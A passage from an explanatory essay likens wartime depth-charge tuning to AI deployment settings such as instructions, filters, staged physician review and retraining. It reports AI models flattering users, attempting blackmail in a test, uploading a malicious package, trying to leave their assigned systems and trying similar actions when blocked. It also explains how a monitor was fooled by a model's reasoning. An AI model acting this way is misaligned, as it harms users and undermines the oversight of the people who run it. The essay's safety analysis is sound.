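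Filters had a similar problem. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but almost at once, because the exercise itself was about hacking. A different filter that checks whether each action is dangerous would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the third model's.

### Flattery and staged human review

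Retraining can also create a fault that developers then have to limit through deployment settings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and it began to flatter them and agree with almost anything. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main one. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version. The restoration came about a week after the update, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

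The new instructions gave OpenAI a quick partial remedy while it prepared the rollback. The rollback came too soon afterward for anyone to tell whether the instructions alone would have been enough. It showed that a company can undo retraining quickly if it runs the model itself. But users do not always welcome a change of model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, so many people missed the older model's manner that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

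Deployment settings can also make flattery worse. Developers often have an agent review its own answer or reconsider it after feedback. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these loops increased harmful agreement with users compared with a single exchange.

Human review is another setting, and an operator can relax it in stages. Suppose an AI treats acne and can prescribe only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a sample.

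Such a scheme would be a sensible way to find common mistakes. If the physician sees no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients with no serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably get through every stage, which is tolerable for acne cream but not for many other drugs.

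### How far the Atlantic parallel holds

AI developers can repeat a trial far more easily than Coastal Command could. No crew ever attacked the same U-boat twice from the same position, once with a deep setting and once with a shallow one. Coastal Command therefore had to consider whether better crews had received the new setting first, or whether the weather had changed. Anthropic's researchers avoided such problems by replaying one transcript with and without a reminder.

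The replays lost some realism because they took place in an imitation of the original environment, with another model inventing some of the computers' responses. The trials of airborne radar had a similar weakness, but a U-boat could not recognise that it was in a trial and change its behaviour, as an AI model might.

Serious failures are even harder to count than sinkings. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents. Developers who waited for such incidents before comparing two settings would learn almost nothing, so they have to measure something more frequent, such as how often a model tries to leave the part of a computer system assigned to it. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs and a later model, Mythos 5.1, in none. The link between these attempts and real incidents is as important as the link between sightings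 and ships saved, but it is much less certain.

Many of these results depend on AI graders, which make mistakes, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. Similarly, a biased count of sinkings could still show which of two depth settings worked better.

Deployment settings clearly leave some room for improvement. Nobody had told the models in the four incidents which systems were in bounds, and the instructions in the blackmail test had created the conflict. As with the crews' aiming error, an operator can gain from correcting such faults only once. Improvements are also harder to find in a product that already has careful instructions, tight permissions and filters. The wartime gains came from a service that had barely examined its own methods, so a company that tests its settings every week should expect smaller gains.

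Opponents also adapt faster. The German navy took months to recognise the new radar, whereas a person attacking a chatbot can try a new wording within seconds and share it with thousands of others. A temporary advantage is still worth having if it takes little effort to gain, and a developer can update a filter without users having to do anything. But a filter's success rate against past jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well it will block new ones.

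Some AI failures involve no opponent. Nobody was trying to make Mythos 5 upload a malicious package, so in this sense the incident resembled a badly set depth charge more than a contest with Dönitz. Unlike a depth charge, however, the model could try alternatives. When Anthropic simulated blocking its actions, it often tried similar ones. A setting that leaves one obvious gap may therefore protect less than a test of single actions suggests.

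The parallel is weakest for models that anyone can download. Coastal Command could order its crews to use the new depth setting, but a developer can't order the people who download a model to use its instructions and filters. They can run the model without either, so the only protection that comes with the download is whatever was trained into the weights.

Even that protection is not secure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites research in which further training weakened a model's safety features, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own records could weaken those features without noticing, so it would need its own tests and filters even if the original developer had been careful.

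### Choosing and combining

Settings are a better first choice than retraining when the fault is specific, the operator controls the system and delay would be harmful. For example, an operator can cut off an internet connection that a task does not need, or limit a prescribing system to a few mild drugs, a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement. Plain instructions are weaker than either measure, but they take minutes to write and a developer can test several on the same day.

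The case for retraining is stronger when nobody can list the dangerous situations in advance. Training on the advice examples improved Claude's behaviour in blackmail scenarios that the examples never mentioned, and a list of prohibitions could not be expected to do this. Retraining also suits long tasks, in which reminders become less effective, and downloaded models, whose users can remove all other safeguards. But its benefit depends heavily on the quality of the examples, and a developer may need many attempts to find good ones.

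Trying an instruction first can also improve retraining. Kutasov and colleagues produced their best examples of resisting temptation by giving the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, collecting its answers, and deleting the instructions before training. The retrained model behaved better even without the instructions. A developer could use the same method to make a successful setting permanent, in roughly the way a squadron's trial became standard practice.

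When a retrained model also has a filter, the chance that harm gets through is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{model attempts it})\times P(\text{filter misses it, given an attempt})$$

Suppose the original model makes 20 harmful attempts in 1,000 tasks and the filter stops 90 per cent of them, so two get through. Retraining then cuts the number of attempts to four. If the filter still stops 90 per cent, an average of 0.4 get through. But retraining may remove mainly the obvious attempts and leave those that look innocent. If the filter stops only half of these, two get through, as many as before retraining.

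Mythos 5 is a reason to take this possibility seriously. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews an agent's work afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. The same mistaken belief had undermined both the model's training and the monitor, and a simple change to what the monitor could see restored much of the protection.
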